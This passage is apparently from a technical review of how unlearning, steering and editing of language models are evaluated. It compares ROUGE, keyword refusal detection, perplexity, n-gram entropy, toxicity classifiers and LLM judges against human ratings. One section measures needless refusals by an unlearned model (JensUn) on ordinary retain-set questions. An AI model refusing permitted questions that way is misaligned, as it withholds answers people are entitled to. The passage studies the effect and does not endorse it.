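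Such errors may also affect which method wins. Singh and colleagues report that the ranking of methods changed slightly when they switched from ROUGE to their own evaluation on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about famous people. On fill-in-the-blank questions, two of the six methods had tied for third under ROUGE and now ranked third and fourth. On ordinary questions, the top two methods swapped places, which put JensUn first.

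The new evaluation also changed the questions. Like the Challenger tests by Peleg and colleagues, it counts a fact as forgotten only if no rewording of the question gets the model to produce it, so the new ranking reflects both the judge and the harder questions. For some methods, Singh and colleagues also report the judge's results on the benchmark's original questions, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives the results for the original questions, where lower numbers mean more forgetting. Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, and GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set. DPO and NPO train the model to treat the old answers as rejected ones.

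| Method | ROUGE score | Judge, original questions (% correct) | Judge, worst case over rewordings (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 40.5 | 68.7 |
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4 | 50.4 |

GradDiff lost first place to JensUn. On the original questions, the judge found no correct answers from GradDiff, which is the best possible result, so its fall to second place must come from the rewordings and not from the change of metric.

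The judge by itself does reverse one pair. ROUGE puts DPO ahead of NPO, the judge puts NPO ahead on the original questions, and the harder questions put DPO ahead again. But the percentages all fit a test of 131 questions, so the judge's preference for NPO rests on five answers. The harder questions also account for most of the rise in the numbers, adding 14 to 28 points, whereas replacing ROUGE with the judge moves them by less than 9 in either direction. (That second comparison is rough, because an average overlap and a percentage of correct answers are different quantities.)

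The RWKU results are only weak evidence against using ROUGE to rank methods, despite its poor item-level agreement on the 360 answers. ROUGE is less reliable for ranking methods with similar scores. For example, GradDiff and JensUn were 0.2 points apart on ROUGE but 16 points apart on the harder questions.

### Looking for keywords

In the Paris example, a keyword test for "Paris" would classify all three answers correctly, which ROUGE-L cannot do. But the keyword test would also accept "The capital of France is not Paris". Keyword tests can also miss correct answers, as when a test for "73s" misses "73 seconds". Researchers can reduce these misses by listing as many acceptable forms as they can think of.

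Keyword matching is also popular for counting refusals. A program counts an output as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This again produces errors in both directions. The program can wrongly count an output in which the model apologizes and then answers in full, or in which a character in a story says "I cannot". It can also miss a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases, such as when the model changes the subject or explains why the topic is sensitive.

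JensUn, which trains a model to respond to forget-set questions with "No idea", provides a measured example of the second error. The obvious way to check for needless refusals is to search for that phrase in the model's answers to other questions. Singh and colleagues generated 4,000 answers to retain-set questions, ten for each of 400 questions. "No idea" never appeared in them, so a detector searching for the phrase would have reported no needless refusals.

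But 3.4% of the answers were refusals in some other wording, and another 0.8% repeated fragments of a refusal over and over. These answers, about 168 in total, affected 11.8% of the questions in at least one version. They were concentrated near certain forgotten topics, making up 9.0% of answers to questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes, but only 0.5% of answers to questions about space missions. A longer list of phrases would have caught more of them, but it would also have to anticipate the repeated fragments, which no one would think of as stock phrases.

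An intervention can change how a model words its refusals, so a keyword list that works well on the original model may miss refusals from the modified one. The count of refusals would then fall even if the model declined just as often. On harmless questions, this error would hide needless refusals caused by the intervention. On harmful questions, it would make a model that still refuses look as if it had started to comply.

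Mixed answers are a problem for any detector that returns only yes or no. A model may say it can't discuss someone and then mention a detail it was supposed to forget. A phrase search records this as a refusal, which a researcher might take as successful unlearning. Singh and colleagues instruct their judge to count such an answer as correct, meaning the model still has the fact. This seems the better rule for unlearning, since the model has revealed the information despite the refusal. A study of how often a model refuses would need to record both parts of the answer.

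### Where overlap is good enough

Word overlap works well when the answer is short and people write it in only one way. One RWKU question is about the year Bruce Lee was born, and its reference answer is "1940". An unlearned model answered 1882 and repeated that year in its explanation, so its recall was 0. When the question was reworded, the model answered "November 27, 1940", for a recall of 1. With a one-word reference, ROUGE-L recall is a keyword test, which is usually enough for a year if the software removes punctuation. F1 is a poor choice here because it would penalize the model for answering in a sentence. Denials and lists of guesses can still cause errors, so reading a sample of the outputs is worthwhile.

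Overlap is also suitable when the model should forget specific wording. If a publisher wants a model to stop reciting passages from a novel, paraphrases are acceptable, so the score should depend on the exact words and their order. However, two unrelated passages of English share many words such as "the" and "of" in the same order, so a long text never scores zero, and its score has to be compared with that of a model that was not trained on the passage.

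*Forget What Comes Next* uses a more exact measure called Exact Memorization, the share of tokens in the forgotten text that a model predicts correctly when given the true text up to that point. In one test, the model reads 1,024 tokens of a passage and then predicts the next 128 in this way. This is a form of teacher forcing, so the score doesn't show how much of the passage the model would recite by itself. Rezaei and colleagues report another measure, Extraction Strength, which is based on the shortest opening of an answer that a model needs before it can produce the rest exactly.

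ROUGE-L remains in use beyond these cases. *Forget What Comes Next*, from November 2026, uses the measure of memorization but also reports ROUGE-L for answers to questions, which keeps its results comparable with earlier work on the same benchmarks. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, October 2026) reports ROUGE-L on the retain set and a separate score for retained knowledge, and the two scores rank its comparison methods differently. On TOFU, DPO scores higher than a method called ReLearn on ROUGE-L (0.55 to 0.47) but lower on retained knowledge (0.70 to 0.82). The same reversal occurs on a second dataset, KnowUnDo, where DPO scores 0.70 to ReLearn's 0.65 on ROUGE-L and 0.66 to 0.82 on retained knowledge.

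ReLearn trains a model on newly written answers, so a likely explanation is that its models keep the facts but word them differently. The two scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. But a reader with only the ROUGE-L scores would have picked DPO as the less damaging method on both datasets.

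## Perplexity and other measures of fluency

Word overlap doesn't measure fluency, so researchers who change a model's behavior usually check for broken text with perplexity. For a text of N tokens:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the scoring model assigns to token i given all the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

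Suppose a model reads "The sock is soft" three times in a row. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | The | sock | is | soft | Perplexity of the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Second time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Third time | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.4 |

Each repetition of a sentence makes the text worse for a reader but lowers its perplexity, because the model assigns a higher probability to a sentence that already appears in the text.

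A model might assign the words in "Rain stitched the harbor to the sky" the probabilities 0.005, 0.0005, 0.4, 0.002, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The sentence's perplexity would then be about 34, or 14 times that of the repeated sentence. Replacing "stitched" with a duller word that is forty times as likely would lower the perplexity to about 20, if the other probabilities stayed the same.

One surprising word raises the perplexity of a short text more than that of a long one. Macocco and colleagues report perplexities for the carrot texts described earlier. The repeated "Carrots are carrot" scored 4.29 and the two sentences about the plant scored 5.15, while another well-formed output, "What is the sound of the carrot?", scored 50.31.

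### Which model scores which text

A perplexity figure means little unless the reader knows which model scored the text. If the changed model scores its own output, the intervention affects both the text and the score. For example, steering that makes a model more likely to write "carrot" also raises the probability it assigns to "carrot" when scoring, so perplexity can stay low while the text gets stranger.

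Researchers can avoid this by scoring the text with the original, unmodified model or an unrelated one. Macocco and colleagues used an outside model, OLMo2-13B, for every output because they didn't know how each method had altered the probabilities. However, an outside model still assigns high probability to repetitive text, so this choice removes only one source of error.

Perplexity values also depend on the scoring model and the kind of text. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports mean perplexities of 2.27 for unsteered text and 2.48 and 2.60 for two kinds of steering. It describes self-scored perplexity as a relative measure, meaning that only the differences between these numbers are informative.

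A third arrangement measures how well the changed model still predicts ordinary language, using a fixed text that people wrote. Because the score doesn't involve the model's own outputs, the model cannot improve it by repeating itself. However, a model could score well and still write badly when answering a particular request.

### Why the most probable text is rarely the best

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that a model's most probable text can be dull and repetitive. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages in several ways and used the same model to measure the perplexity of the results. Human-written continuations had a perplexity of 12.38. When the model always chose the most probable next token, perplexity fell to 1.50, and 74% of the passages ended in a repeated phrase. When it sampled from all possible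 tokens, perplexity rose to 22.73. Few of those passages ended in repetition, but many were incoherent.

Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears, which helps explain why a model that has started to loop rarely stops. They concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible.

Human ratings show the same pattern. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences of widely varying probability. Ratings rose with a sentence's log-probability up to about −58, then fell. If the sentences had 30 tokens, as in the main experiment, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. The most probable continuations simply copied the prompt.

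### Aiming for normal perplexity

If very high and very low perplexity are both bad signs, researchers could measure how far it moves from its normal value in either direction. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, does this with the absolute value of log(steered perplexity / unsteered perplexity), so a fall to 0.72 times the baseline counts the same as a rise to 1.39 times. The absolute value was necessary because steering Qwen3-1.7B toward formal or complex language often made the writing more generic, which lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 times the baseline.

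Average perplexity can look normal even when many outputs are broken. Stronger steering toward formality gave a perplexity of 1.15 times the baseline, close enough to pass, although one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop. Scoring the texts with a separate model confirmed that the near-baseline perplexity was not an artifact of self-scoring. Pletenev therefore also rejects any setting where more than 5% of completions are either empty or so repetitive that fewer than half of their four-word sequences are unique.

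Unlearning can cause larger errors. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested nine unlearned versions of Llama 2 on private information from the KnowUnDo dataset. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the models' answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the original model and four of the nine unlearned versions.

| Model | Perplexity on forget-set answers | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.60 | 4.90 |
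| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original on the retain set | 43.71 | 1.20 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set and updates limited to selected parameters | 9.61 | 1.11 |
| ReLearn | 13.23 | 4.94 |

The first gradient-ascent model has by far the best perplexity in the table but the worst fluency. The NPO model's perplexity is only 1.12 times the original's, so it would pass even a check on distance from the baseline, but its answers are close to unreadable. Three volunteers who rated answers from unlearned models gave average fluency scores of 1.02 for gradient ascent, 1.18 for NPO and 4.90 for ReLearn, so the mismatch between perplexity and fluency is not due to GPT-4o rating too harshly.

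Across all ten models, the Spearman correlation between perplexity and fluency, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.75. It should be negative, since lower perplexity is supposed to mean better text. For the same models' answers to retain-set questions, the correlation is only 0.16. The relation between perplexity and fluency thus depended on the questions as well as the intervention.

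### Cheap metrics compared with a judge

Macocco and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of steering metrics that take little compute. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They tested each of these eight models unchanged and with each of five methods (prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering), which makes 48 combinations.

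The main task was to make the model write about one of 60 target concepts, including carrot, sock, kidney and golf, in response to generic requests such as "Describe a place." For each concept, model and method, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. In a second task, they tried to make the models less toxic. A large model, OLMo2-32B, rated the outputs from 0 to 2 on each quality.

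When steering made a base model write about the concept, it usually made the text less fluent and less relevant to the request. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent but mostly ignored the steering. Prompting and fine-tuning were better at introducing concepts, while steering was better at reducing toxicity.

The researchers then averaged each cheap metric and each judge rating for the 48 combinations and correlated the averages.

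| Cheap metric | Judge's rating | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of output to the concept's name | Presence of the concept | 0.97 |
| Toxicity classifier | Absence of toxicity | 0.96 |
| Similarity of output to the request | Instruction following | 0.83 |
| Type-token ratio (different words / total words) | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Perplexity | Fluency | 0 |

Perplexity was an unreliable measure of fluency at both low and high values. Low values came from both fluent text and endless repetition, and high values came from both odd text and fine-tuned models with an elaborate style. When asked to describe a sound, for example, a model fine-tuned on socks wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Such opposite relationships can cancel out and leave no overall correlation, as in the earlier example where the correlation changed sign after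 an intervention.

Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for judging individual texts. Their result doesn't support using it to compare models, because the correlation of 0 comes from comparing averages across models and methods. It doesn't show whether perplexity would do better at comparing methods applied to a single model.

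Despite its near-perfect result, concept similarity is much less dependable for a single output than for an average over thousands. Outputs that the judge rated 0, 1 and 2 for presence of the concept had mean similarities of 0.07, 0.20 and 0.39, with standard deviations of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.15, so the three groups overlap considerably.

### How far the judge agrees with people

These correlations all compare one automatic score with another. To check the judge, the researchers divided 1,200 outputs among themselves and rated them using the judge's instructions, without knowing which model or method produced each one. They rated another 200 for toxicity. Their published counts for the main task add up to 1,188.

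| Quality | Weighted kappa between people and judge | Same rating | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the concept | 0.779 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 0.456 | 817 | 326 | 45 |
| Absence of toxicity | 0.856 | 172 | 28 | 0 |

Much of the disagreement on instruction following arose because some models, when asked to "Explain a belief", defined the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular one. The judge rated such answers as fully relevant, but the human raters did not. In 176 cases, people gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2.

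The raters agreed well on 30 additional outputs, with an average kappa of 0.82. This suggests the human ratings were fairly consistent, although the sample was small and all the raters were study authors.

This check supports the judge, but Macocco and colleagues never compared type-token ratio or perplexity with the human ratings directly. A metric that correlates well with the judge may correlate less well with people, even if the judge correlates well with them. The study doesn't report the correlation between the judge's average fluency ratings and the human averages, but if it were 0.9, type-token ratio, which correlates with the judge at 0.81, could correlate with the human averages at anything from 0.47 to 0.98. For perplexity, the range would be −0.44 to 0.44. Computing both metrics on the 1,200 rated outputs would take very little work and could narrow these ranges.

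### Counting repeated words

The sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its type-token ratio is 0.6. A model that writes it ten times still uses only six different words, and the ratio falls to 0.06. The ratio is therefore well suited to the steered models in this study, which usually failed by repeating the target concept. The judge and the human raters had the same instructions, which listed repetition as a reason to give a fluency rating of 0.

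Length may account for part of the correlation of 0.81. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words such as "the" and "of" recur. Instruction-tuned models, especially after fine-tuning, typically wrote shorter texts with more varied vocabulary, and their fluency ratings were close to the maximum. The ratio could therefore have separated the two types of model partly by length. The metrics changed little when the researchers raised the limit to 300 tokens, but length differences between outputs under the same limit could still have had an effect. Comparing only the first 50 words of each output would be a better test.

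Type-token ratio cannot detect that a text is made of random words. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes this sentence, which an automatic search produced: "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." All eleven words are different, so it has a perfect ratio of 1. Shuffling the words of a text leaves its ratio unchanged, and the ratio does not penalize the grammatical errors in a sentence such as "The dog chase cats at park." Macocco and colleagues themselves doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage.

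Editing studies more often use n-gram entropy, which measures the variety of short word sequences. For sequences of n words:

Hₙ = −Σ f(w) × log₂ f(w)

The sum covers every distinct sequence w, and f(w) is that sequence's share of all the n-word sequences in the text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) define fluency as a weighted average of the entropies for two-word and three-word sequences. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) still uses this measure of fluency, with weights of 2/3 for pairs and 4/3 for triples. These weights add up to 2, so they must be halved to give an average.

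A long text that repeats "carrots are carrot" contains only three different word pairs and three different triples, each about equally common, so the pair and triple entropies are both about log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In a 100-word text where no pair or triple occurs twice, both are about 6.6 bits. Published scores are in the hundreds, evidently because researchers multiply the result by 100.

In experiments by Meng and colleagues, unedited GPT-2 XL scored 626.6. ROME, their own editing method, scored 621.9, and a competing method scored 383.0. The measure clearly detected severe repetition, but it missed a loss of fluency that human raters noticed after ROME edits.

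Like type-token ratio, n-gram entropy is high for random words, because they seldom form the same pair twice. But it tends to rise with length, while type-token ratio tends to fall. A text of 50 words with no repeated pair has a pair entropy of 5.6 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for 100 words. An intervention that shortens answers can therefore make them look more fluent by type-token ratio and less fluent by n-gram entropy, even if a reader would see no difference.

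*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what n-gram entropy can miss. The researchers made two separate edits to GPT-2 XL and tested each edited model on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations.

| False fact added by the edit | N-gram entropy | Perplexity on human text | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft makes Motion (an Apple product) | 612 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
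| Vanderbilt University has its headquarters in Toronto | 643 | 68 | 70.8% |

The first edit left the model only slightly better than guessing, but its entropy was close to the usual value for an unedited model. Locality was even more misleading in this example, where the ruined model scored a perfect 1 and the healthy one scored 0.

### When high perplexity is a useful warning

Perplexity works much better when the likely fault is gibberish. Graham and colleagues search for prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a model, and the search often produces sentences like the one about shingles. On a sample of these prompts, human fluency ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, which rises as perplexity falls. They still set a lower limit on perplexity, because very low values often mean that the prompt repeats a word.

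Perplexity has also agreed with people about ordinary generated text. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports that perplexity's correlation with human judgments of web text was 0.81 for how human-like the text was, 0.64 for how interesting it was and 0.74 for how sensible it was. The result of 0 for steering therefore does not apply to every use of perplexity. Before using it, researchers need to read some outputs to find out whether the intervention tends to produce strange text, repetitive text or both.

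### An alarm for collapsed models

Yang and colleagues use perplexity on human text to detect model collapse, a severe loss of ability across many tasks that a single edit can cause. When they used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model could no longer write coherent text. They chose perplexity because running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long.

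Researchers collected 10,000 English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, with smaller sets of 1,000 and 50 for faster tests. They then edited three models repeatedly to produce versions with 23 levels of perplexity, from normal to about 50,000, and tested these versions on tasks such as answering questions and completing passages. Higher perplexity generally went with worse performance.

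For quick screening, a model counted as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68. Single ROME edits from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2. Each count is less than one in 200 of the dataset's facts, so an average over all edits could easily hide the collapses, but checking perplexity after each edit makes them easy to find.

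A perplexity below 1,000 doesn't show that a model is undamaged. After 107 ordinary edits with another method, MEMIT, Llama 2 had a perplexity of only about 100, but its accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. A perplexity below 1,000 also doesn't show whether the edits worked. On a set of difficult edits, MEMIT kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity low, at 73, but succeeded in only 23 of 107 attempts. Yang and colleagues recommend using perplexity to detect drastic changes in one model, not to make precise comparisons between models.

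### Confidence and correctness

Smaller changes in perplexity on a reference text are harder to interpret, because perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using tasks with one correct answer, and its results concern correctness rather than fluency.

Perplexity can stay low even when a model makes a mistake. Suppose a model copies a 1,000-digit string of 0s and 1s and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.999. The perplexity of the correct answer is 1.001. On another string, the model gets one digit wrong because it gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.001. Perplexity rises only to 1.008, because it averages over all 1,000 digits and the model predicted the other 999 well. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of language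 models, a model that copies arbitrarily long strings with near certainty must copy some other strings incorrectly while their perplexity stays close to 1, the lowest possible value. One wrong name in a long article could likewise have little effect on perplexity.

Perplexity can also be better (lower) for the less accurate of two models. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that makes yes-or-no predictions with the same confidence every time. If it is right 60% of the time and 60% confident, its perplexity is 1.96. A second model that is right 80% of the time but 99% confident has a perplexity of 2.53, because each confident mistake raises perplexity so much. At that confidence, it would need to be right about 86% of the time to match the first model.

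To test this in practice, they trained a model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s and saved copies of it throughout training. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 digits, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity reliably identified the better copies. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. A modest rise in perplexity after an edit could likewise mean the model has become overconfident on unfamiliar text, even if it answers as many questions correctly as before.

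## Classifiers and language models as judges

Researchers use learned scorers, which are models that rate texts, to measure qualities that perplexity and word counts can't, such as whether a text insults someone or answers the request. A learned scorer is usually a classifier or an LLM judge.

A classifier learns from texts that people have labeled, often thousands of them. The labels determine what the classifier counts as "toxic" or "joyful", so changing either definition requires new labels. A classifier can learn to react to words that merely tend to occur in a category, and it is less reliable on texts unlike its training examples.

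Researchers can change what an LLM judge measures by rewriting a sentence of its rubric. One rubric can cover 500 concepts, whereas classifiers would need labeled examples of each. But a judge costs more to run than a classifier, and it may apply the rubric differently than people would. Its ratings can also depend on things that aren't in the rubric, such as the length of a response.

Classifiers and language model judges both reduce the unpleasant work people have to do. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) surveyed the people who rated toxic text for the study, and 62% reported at least once that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without such text.

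### Toxicity scores before and after mitigation

Welbl and colleagues used those human ratings to test whether a toxicity classifier still works after researchers have made a model less toxic. They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and applied three interventions, separately and together:

- They trained new versions of the model on filtered data. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the training documents.
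- They generated up to four outputs per prompt and kept the one that a toxicity classifier scored lowest, stopping early if a score was very low.
- They used PPLM, an early steering method that adjusts the model's activations toward text with low predicted toxicity.

The main metric came from Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. Its score is the estimated probability that a text is toxic, so a text with a score of 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one with 0.5, but not necessarily more offensive. The model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and the researchers checked whether any scored above 0.5. With the original model, at least one did for 87% of toxic prompts and 44% of harmless ones. Strict filtering combined with output selection reduced these figures to 8% and 1%.

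At least three people then rated each of about 300 continuations per version. High classifier scores had become rare, so the researchers included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this when computing averages. On average, people and the classifier largely agreed. Versions with lower classifier scores also had lower human toxicity ratings, so the interventions had reduced toxicity.

The classifier did much worse on the individual outputs that it still flagged after strong mitigation. People considered most texts with a score above 0.75 harmless. Examples include a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90), an advertisement for a double bass course (0.95) and a review of a music program called "Idiot B+" (0.81).

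The table shows the Spearman correlation between human ratings and each of two classifiers. The researchers used the second classifier, which is based on a language model called BERT, to select outputs.

| Version | Perspective API | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Strictest training filter and output selection | 0.17 | 0.43 |
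| All three interventions | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Output selection only | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PPLM only | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Mitigation did not always weaken the correlation. For Perspective API, the correlation rose when the researchers used PPLM alone and matched its original value when they combined all three methods. However, that combination left only three continuations in the top score band, so there is little evidence about its high-scoring outputs.

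Noisier human ratings probably don't explain the lower values. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, was 0.49 for the original model and 0.48 across all versions.

### Why the errors change

The share of flagged texts that are false alarms can rise even if a classifier gets no worse at recognizing harmless text. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 outputs, 100 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 80 of the toxic outputs and 5% of the harmless ones. An intervention then removes nearly all the toxic text that the classifier can recognize, but only half of the toxic text that it misses.

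| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 4 |
| Toxic but missed | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless but flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 855 | 937 |

Before the intervention, 64% of flagged outputs are toxic. Afterwards only 8% are, because toxic text has become rare while the classifier still flags 5% of harmless text. This would happen with any intervention that reduces toxicity, even one that never used a classifier.

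The missed outputs are a separate problem, caused by selecting against the classifier or one that misses similar outputs. In the example, the classifier originally caught 80% of toxic outputs but now catches only 29%. Reducing the number of flagged outputs further would mostly remove harmless text and leave most of the remaining toxic text undetected.

Welbl and colleagues found that the false alarms often involved particular groups of people. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's outputs and 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of outputs scoring above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

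The classifier's results also differed between dialects, but human ratings showed no clear difference. The researchers prompted the filtered model with tweets in African-American English and in what they call White Aligned English. The classifier flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the first group and 14% of the second. Average human toxicity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.02 (standard error 0.03) for the first group and 0.04 (standard error 0.04) for the second.

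Filtering with such a classifier can pass its errors on to the model. The filtered versions became worse at predicting text in general, and most of all text about or by marginalized groups. On LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses distant context in a passage, the strictest filter reduced accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9%. Yet human ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency hardly changed, so reading the outputs alone would not have revealed this side effect.

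Cutting texts off after 20 tokens caused further errors, because a word cut off partway can look like an insult. When Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and ended each text at a complete sentence, the share of harmless prompts with at least one flagged continuation fell from 44% to 37% for the original model and from 17% to 4% with the strictest filter. The filter therefore appeared to reduce toxicity by a factor of about 2.6 with the short texts and about 9 with the longer ones. Both the change in length and the cleaner endings could have contributed.

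More recent evidence is compatible with these results. Macocco and colleagues found a close match between a toxicity classifier and an LLM judge, but this match was also in averages, not in which individual outputs were flagged.

### The three ratings in AxBench

Steering studies often target concepts for which nobody has trained a classifier. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses a language model to generate training and test data from short descriptions of such concepts. It compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning by having an LLM judge rate the long, open-ended answers that each method produces.

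The judge gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. A relevance rating of 0, for example, means the answer is unrelated to the instruction, 1 means the connection is minimal or indirect, and 2 means the answer addresses the instruction directly. SteerScope, the later set of steering tests, uses the same scales.

Separate ratings distinguish failures that a single grade could hide. A model that endlessly repeats "carrot" might get 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, while a model that ignores the steering and writes a good answer would get 0 for the concept and 2 for the other ratings. A judge giving one overall grade might give both a 1, and researchers would not know whether to strengthen the steering or weaken it. With separate ratings, researchers can also validate each one, which matters because a judge can match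 people well on one quality and poorly on another, as Xenos and colleagues found when they compared human and LLM ratings on these scales.

In AxBench's own small human check, five participants rated 30 outputs each, according to Yang and colleagues, who developed SteerScope. The correlation was 0.57 among the participants and 0.58 between them and the judge.

The judge appears to agree with people about as well as another person would, but the sample is too small to show that the two are interchangeable. If all five participants rated the same 30 outputs, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.78, so the true agreement could be too weak to be useful or better than most pairs of human raters achieve. The sample is large enough to show that the judge's ratings are related to people's, but not that the judge is equally reliable for each steering method.

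How to interpret 0.58 also depends on how the researchers combined the human ratings. If it is the judge's average correlation with individual participants, the judge did about as well as a participant. If it is the judge's correlation with the five participants' average rating, the judge did worse than a participant would. Averaging removes some of the participants' individual errors, so another person whose ratings correlated at 0.57 with each participant's would correlate at about 0.70 with their average.

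*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) similarly compared the judge's scores with the average of three human ratings for each of 198 answers. The correlation was 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was. Both values were higher than the agreement among individual raters, and the paper gives averaging as a likely reason.

The AxBench check was small, but Yang and colleagues later relied on it for their own judge, which they used to compare 23 methods. Some of those methods appeared after AxBench, and a new method may introduce errors that the judge has never been tested on.

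Another steering study, *MetaSteer* (2026), compared its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one postgraduate student on 50 outputs from two earlier benchmarks. Both rated the outputs using the same prompt, and their intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently two raters score the same items, was about 0.70. This is some evidence for trusting the judge, but with only one human rater, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from errors in the human ratings.

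A judge isn't always necessary. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, steered a model toward individual temperatures, such as 35 °C, and checked the results with an adapted AxBench rubric. For concepts like these, they also searched the outputs for the target term, allowing a small margin. That search takes almost no compute and provides a second result to compare with the judge's ratings.

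### Emotions and analogies

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected far more human ratings in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 toward anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise at eight strengths, including zero. After excluding people who failed a screening test or finished suspiciously fast, they had more than 7,000 ratings from 190 native English speakers. Ten people rated the texts in each of 19 sets for emotional intensity and comprehensibility.

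Smaller human evaluations of activation steering came before the one by Diallo and colleagues, who call theirs the first in their introduction. AxBench included a human check, and *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of changing a model's emotional expression, with its own authors as raters.

Diallo and colleagues scored comprehensibility automatically by asking the model that had written the texts to rate them from 1 to 10. The mean correlation between human and model-based quality ratings was 0.776, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. The model's ratings accounted for between about 2% and about 97% of the variation in the human ratings, so the mean is a poor guide to whether the automatic score will agree with human ratings in a particular case.

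A good judge can still show a low correlation if the texts vary little in quality, because even small errors can then obscure the differences. In this study, steering strength explained much of the variation in emotional intensity ratings for disgust (a partial eta squared of 0.616) but little for surprise (0.042). If quality varied as unevenly across emotions, some correlations would be low for that reason alone.

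If a set includes very strong steering, a few obviously broken texts can raise the correlation between automatic and human ratings, as outlying systems do in machine translation. The study found that a moderate strength of about 0.15 made the emotions stronger while the text stayed comprehensible. Someone choosing between strengths of 0.10 and 0.15 would need to know whether the ratings agree within that narrow range.

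The classifier used to measure emotion had a reported accuracy of 66% on a balanced test, where guessing would give about 14%, so it makes too many errors to be reliable for single texts. It also outputs the probability of each emotion rather than its intensity, and a text can be clearly joyful without being intensely joyful. Human intensity ratings were therefore needed to show that readers could notice the change in strength.

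For a validation study in *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered models to explain things through analogies, such as comparing the start of an internet connection to knocking on a door before a conversation. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and relevance.

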